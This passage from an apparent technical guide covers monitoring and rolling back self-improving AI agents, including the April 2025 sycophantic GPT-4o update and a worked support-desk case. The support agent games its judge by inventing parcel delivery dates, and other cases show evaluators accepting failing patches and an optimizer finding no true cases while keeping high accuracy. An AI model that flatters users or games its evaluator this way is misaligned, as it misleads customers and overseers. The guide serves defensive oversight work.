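6. Recalibrate the repaired proxy against past outcomes.
7. Restart the loop, with more audits than before.

Operators restore the old version before they repair the proxy, because finding the cause may take weeks and customers would otherwise keep using the worse version.

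### Checking that the alarm is real

Suppose the proxy breaks once per 1,000 accepted changes and the operator audits 10% of them, so there is one real break per 100 audits. With a threshold of 20, the restarting detector raises a false alarm about once per 118 audits, so only about 54% of its alarms are real. With a threshold of 200, about 93% are real.

After an alarm, the operator should split new customers at random between the current version and an older, trusted one. The audits that set off the alarm can't confirm that performance fell, because the alarm goes off when results happen to look bad. For the same reason, they tend to exaggerate any fall, just as the best of 100 scores exaggerates a gain. The random split measures the combined effect of all the changes since the older version, which is often larger than the effect of any one of them. Detecting a fall from 70% to 62% of problems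 resolved takes about 430 customers for each version. At 300 problems a day, enrolling them takes three days, followed by the usual seven-day wait.

If the suspected fault could do serious harm, such as revealing customers' addresses, the operator should restore the old version at once and investigate afterwards.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Some warnings come from people rather than detectors, and an operator may be tempted to ignore them when the measurements look good. In April 2025, OpenAI had good measurements for an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and released it despite such warnings. People trained and released the update, so this was not a self-improving loop, but they had to decide whether to accept it, which is the decision an acceptance gate automates.

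The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

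Before the launch, the offline tests generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

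The favourable measures were less independent than they may have looked. The A/B test metrics included thumbs ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would do well on both the reward and the A/B tests.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see problems in the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous model that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure affected many people.

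Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new models early. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B test results are good. In its earlier account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Both accounts were published within days of the withdrawal, so they describe plans rather than results.

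A vague doubt about an update can justify delaying its release while someone designs a test for it. If the staff who phone the support agent's customers think that recent chats feel wrong, the operator can pause the loop and phone more customers, even if every score is rising. The case doesn't show that every vague doubt should block a release, because neither account reports how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

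### Choosing a version to restore

The alarm comes some time after the break, so the version in use just before the alarm is rarely the right one to restore. With a restarting detector, the last audit at which the product was 1 gives a rough estimate of when the break began. The operator should restore a version from before that audit that did well in a direct comparison on real outcomes.

A study at Massachusetts General Hospital supports choosing among past versions of a system instead of trying to correct a failing one. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) studied a system that repeatedly rewrote its own prompts for detecting symptoms in clinical text. The group's summary, *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), covers three symptoms: shortness of breath (23% of cases), chest pain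 (12%) and brain fog after Covid (3%). The system's sensitivity, the share of true cases it found, swung between 100% and zero from one version to the next, and the swings were worse for rarer symptoms.

At one point the system had 95% accuracy on brain fog without finding a single true case, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. If 3% of cases are positive, missing them all lowers accuracy by only three points. The other two points lost must have come from false alarms, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher, at 97%.

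The researchers tried two remedies. A "guiding agent" watched the process and redirected it when something went wrong. When the system became too cautious, the guiding agent pushed it to report more cases, but the system overshot and the swings grew. A "selector agent" picked the best of all the versions after the process had finished. This prevented the collapse, and the chosen versions beat expert-written word lists by 331% on brain fog and 7% on chest pain.

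The large figure is relative to the word list's performance on a rare symptom, so the two percentages don't show equally good detection. The selector also needed labelled cases and a better measure than accuracy, because accuracy could have led it to choose a version that found nothing. The failure of one guide doesn't prove that steering never works. *Improving the Improver* (2026) describes a more cautious design for medical agents, which weighs the current error, past evidence and the risks of a proposed change, and has a separate judge decide whether to adopt the change. Still, an operator facing an alarm is safer restoring a measured version than asking the agent to correct itself.

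### What a rollback leaves behind

How hard it is to undo a change depends on where the system stored it. Code and prompts are the easiest to restore. The operator loads the old files, along with the settings, tools and underlying model they ran with.

Code and prompts are the easiest to restore. The operator loads the old files, along with the settings, tools and underlying model they ran with.

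Memories and skills are harder to roll back, because the agent may have copied a bad entry into later ones. Suppose the support agent stores the lesson that customers calm down when they get a firm delivery date. It later merges this lesson with two others into a general note on late parcels, then writes a skill based on the note. Deleting the original lesson leaves the note and the skill in place. If every entry lists the entries and transcripts it came from, a program can follow those links to find everything derived from the lesson.

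*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes similar bookkeeping for scores in a system where agents evolve together with the evaluators that score them. The system records which evaluators influenced each stored score. When a new evaluator replaces an old one, the system deletes only the scores that depended on the old one and recalculates the totals. It keeps the agents' outputs, which can count again once the new evaluator has scored them. In a run without this deletion, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, so the old evaluator's scores continued to guide the search.

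Such links help less if the agent reads its whole memory before writing each entry, because every later entry then descends from the bad one and the operator has to roll the entire memory back to an earlier date. The operator also needs to quarantine the transcripts from the bad period, because the agent could relearn the lesson from them or, like Vaid's agents, copy a shortcut.

The operator needs saved checkpoints to restore earlier weights, because training spreads the influence of each example across the whole model and nobody can simply delete what it learned from one of them. The operator also needs a record of the training data, since retraining on chats from the period when the model was faulty could bring the fault back.

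*VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) avoids part of this problem by training every new version of a driving model from the same original checkpoint. Improvements accumulate in the judge's scoring guide and the choice of training examples, where people can inspect them. An operator could undo a bad round by returning to the earlier guide and examples. The drawback is having to repeat the training, which took 2,700 steps on 20 servers with H100 processors.

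Rolling back the system does not undo what it has already done in the world. For example, customers who received a false delivery date will still be waiting for their parcels.

### Should the evaluator change too?

A loop restored to an old version may well find the same exploit again if the judge isn't repaired. But changing the judge makes its new scores hard to compare with its old ones, and a loop that can alter its own standard may lower it. *RubricRefine* (2026), a method for correcting an agent's code before it runs, keeps one scoring guide throughout each task so that the standard doesn't change.

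A fixed judge can stop being useful over a longer run. When Iacob and colleagues kept the same reviewer for a whole search, it ended up accepting all 75 of the paper-writing agent's validation papers. Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers in the comparison data. In VeriFine, the first judge's scores for reasoning had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on ordinary driving scenes, but only 0.07 on difficult scenes that a later driving model handled. After a repair, the correlation on the difficult scenes rose to 0.74.

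The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes evaluators only at set points. Between them, one frozen evaluator scores every agent while the search develops rival evaluators. The rivals are tested on an anchor, a fixed set of cases whose right answers come from people or objective tests. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if it has a higher cautious score on the anchor. This score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the plausible values of an evaluator's true accuracy after it has judged S anchor cases correctly and F wrongly. An evaluator with 80 right out of 100 scores about 0.73, while a rival with 9 right out of 10 scores only 0.64 because ten cases are weak evidence.

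With this method, the best coding agent solved 82.1% of 28 withheld tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator, a difference of only two tasks. The code reviewers that evolved alongside it were mostly poor. The six before the last accepted between 82% and 100% of patches that failed the tests. The last accepted 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. The best coder appeared while the lenient reviewers were in use, so its advantage probably owed little to accurate reviews. Most of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, which may explain more of the advantage.

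VeriFine keeps a second judge fixed for comparisons. The working judge scores a driving model's reasoning from camera images, using a guide with separate criteria such as safety. The fixed judge compares the reasoning with reference explanations that people have checked. Every 150 training steps, the system calculates

G = |change in the working judge's score − change in the fixed judge's score|.

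A repair starts when G is large or the fixed judge's score has not improved recently. The system collects difficult cases from the newest model, and people score them. An agent then rewords the guide and changes its examples but keeps the criteria the same. Scores produced with the new guide must match people's scores more closely on the new cases without getting substantially worse on the old ones. Because G does not depend on direction, a repair can also start when the working judge has missed a real gain.

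Over three rounds, the driving model's score from the fixed judge rose 18%, from 60.56 to 71.61. The fixed judge is still a proxy, because it is a language model trained on scores from other language models, and its correlation with human scores was 0.82. A measure closer to driving itself improved by only 1%. The average distance between the predicted path and the one a human driver took was 2.139 metres at the start, 2.177 after the first round and 2.117 at the end. This measure is also imperfect, because training didn't reward path accuracy and a safe path can differ from the human's.

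Both systems let the working evaluator change while keeping a reference fixed. The evidence favours this over never changing the evaluator, provided the evaluator stays fixed between repairs. The reference limits what repair can achieve. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the reference is weak or biased, and that even a good reference confines them to the distinctions it contains. A support desk has an advantage here because its customers keep supplying new outcomes.

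### When repairs wear out the alarm

Small repairs to an evaluator can work well. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent's own evaluator passed faulty work on files and an outside check caught it. Each time, the system compared the faulty result with a correct one and found the requirement missing from the evaluator, such as the exact text or a nested folder. All three repaired evaluators rejected the faulty work and otherwise kept their earlier verdicts.

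Repairing the judge becomes dangerous when the operator does it after every alarm. Each repair removes a fault that the alarm can detect, so if the operator keeps patching the judge until the alarm stops, the remaining faults may be ones it can't detect. Avoiding the alarm then becomes another proxy target. Alarms based on probes or planted shortcuts are especially likely to become unreliable this way, since they are themselves proxies. Audits of real outcomes should stay reliable for longer because each one uses new customers.

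Choosing among many possible repairs adds to the problem. Suppose the operator tries 20 versions of the judge's instructions on 50 chats from the bad period, and each version is really 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the best will appear about 90% accurate by luck alone. Zhou and colleagues allow up to 20 versions per round, but they test the result on separate cases, which other people scored without seeing the judge's marks. Lu likewise warns that the data used to select a judge's successors can't be used to certify the judge.

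Repairs also make the judge more complicated. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a method that adds criteria to a scoring guide and then prunes the weak ones. After two rounds, the guides matched experts' guides more closely on all four benchmarks, but they were 19% to 82% longer. They would have grown faster without pruning. Long lists of special cases are hard for staff to check.

To preserve some independent evidence, an operator can use half of the bad chats to repair the judge and keep the other half sealed to test it. The operator should keep the alarm's threshold and its method of sampling customers the same during the repair. Otherwise nobody can tell whether fewer alarms mean the judge has improved.

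### The support agent's response to one alarm

Suppose the alarm goes off when version 41 of the support agent is in use. The judge's average mark has risen from 7.9 to 8.4 since version 25, the last version to do well in a head-to-head test with real customers. The table shows how the operator responds.

| Day | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Close the gate, stop the agent from writing to memory and copy the whole system | Version 41 stays in use for now |
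| 1–4 | Split 1,200 new problems at random between versions 41 and 25 | 600 problems for each |
| 5–11 | Give everyone version 25 while waiting for the outcomes | Version 41 resolved 62% and version 25 resolved 70% |
| 12–20 | Keep version 25, find the cause and repair the judge | The judge had rewarded delivery dates that the agent made up |
| 21 | Rescore the saved test replies from past experiments | New estimates of how well the judge predicts outcomes |
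| 22 | Reopen the gate | Every draft gets a live experiment |

The eight-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 13 points, so the alarm was almost certainly real. Confirming it left about 48 more problems unresolved than if everyone had received version 25 during the test. The test was still reasonable, because nearly half of all alarms may be false.

The detector's product was last at 1 just before change 30, which stored the lesson about firm delivery dates. The agent had begun to give dates without tracing the parcel. It has written 60 memory entries since version 25, and nine of them, identified by their links, are the lesson and the entries derived from it. The operator restores the whole memory from version 25, discards those nine entries and later tests the other 51 together as a single candidate. Staff also search the chats since change 30 for dates that the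 carrier's records don't support, and write to the customers who were given them.

A transcript doesn't show whether a delivery date is true, so rewording the judge's instructions wouldn't be enough. The repaired judge is also given the carrier's records. Staff grade 100 chats from each version, use half of them to adjust the judge and keep the rest sealed. On the sealed chats, the new judge no longer scores version 41 higher, and its grades still agree with the staff's earlier ones on other kinds of problem.

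For the next two months, the shop runs about two live experiments a week and records the judge's prediction before each one. About 16 results are too few to prove that the judge is reliable, but they would probably expose another large failure. The operator waits until the two months are over before letting high-scoring drafts skip the experiment again, and then audits them at twice the previous rate. If another alarm is traced to delivery dates, the operator will stop relying on the judge for drafts about late parcels and test each of them with customers.
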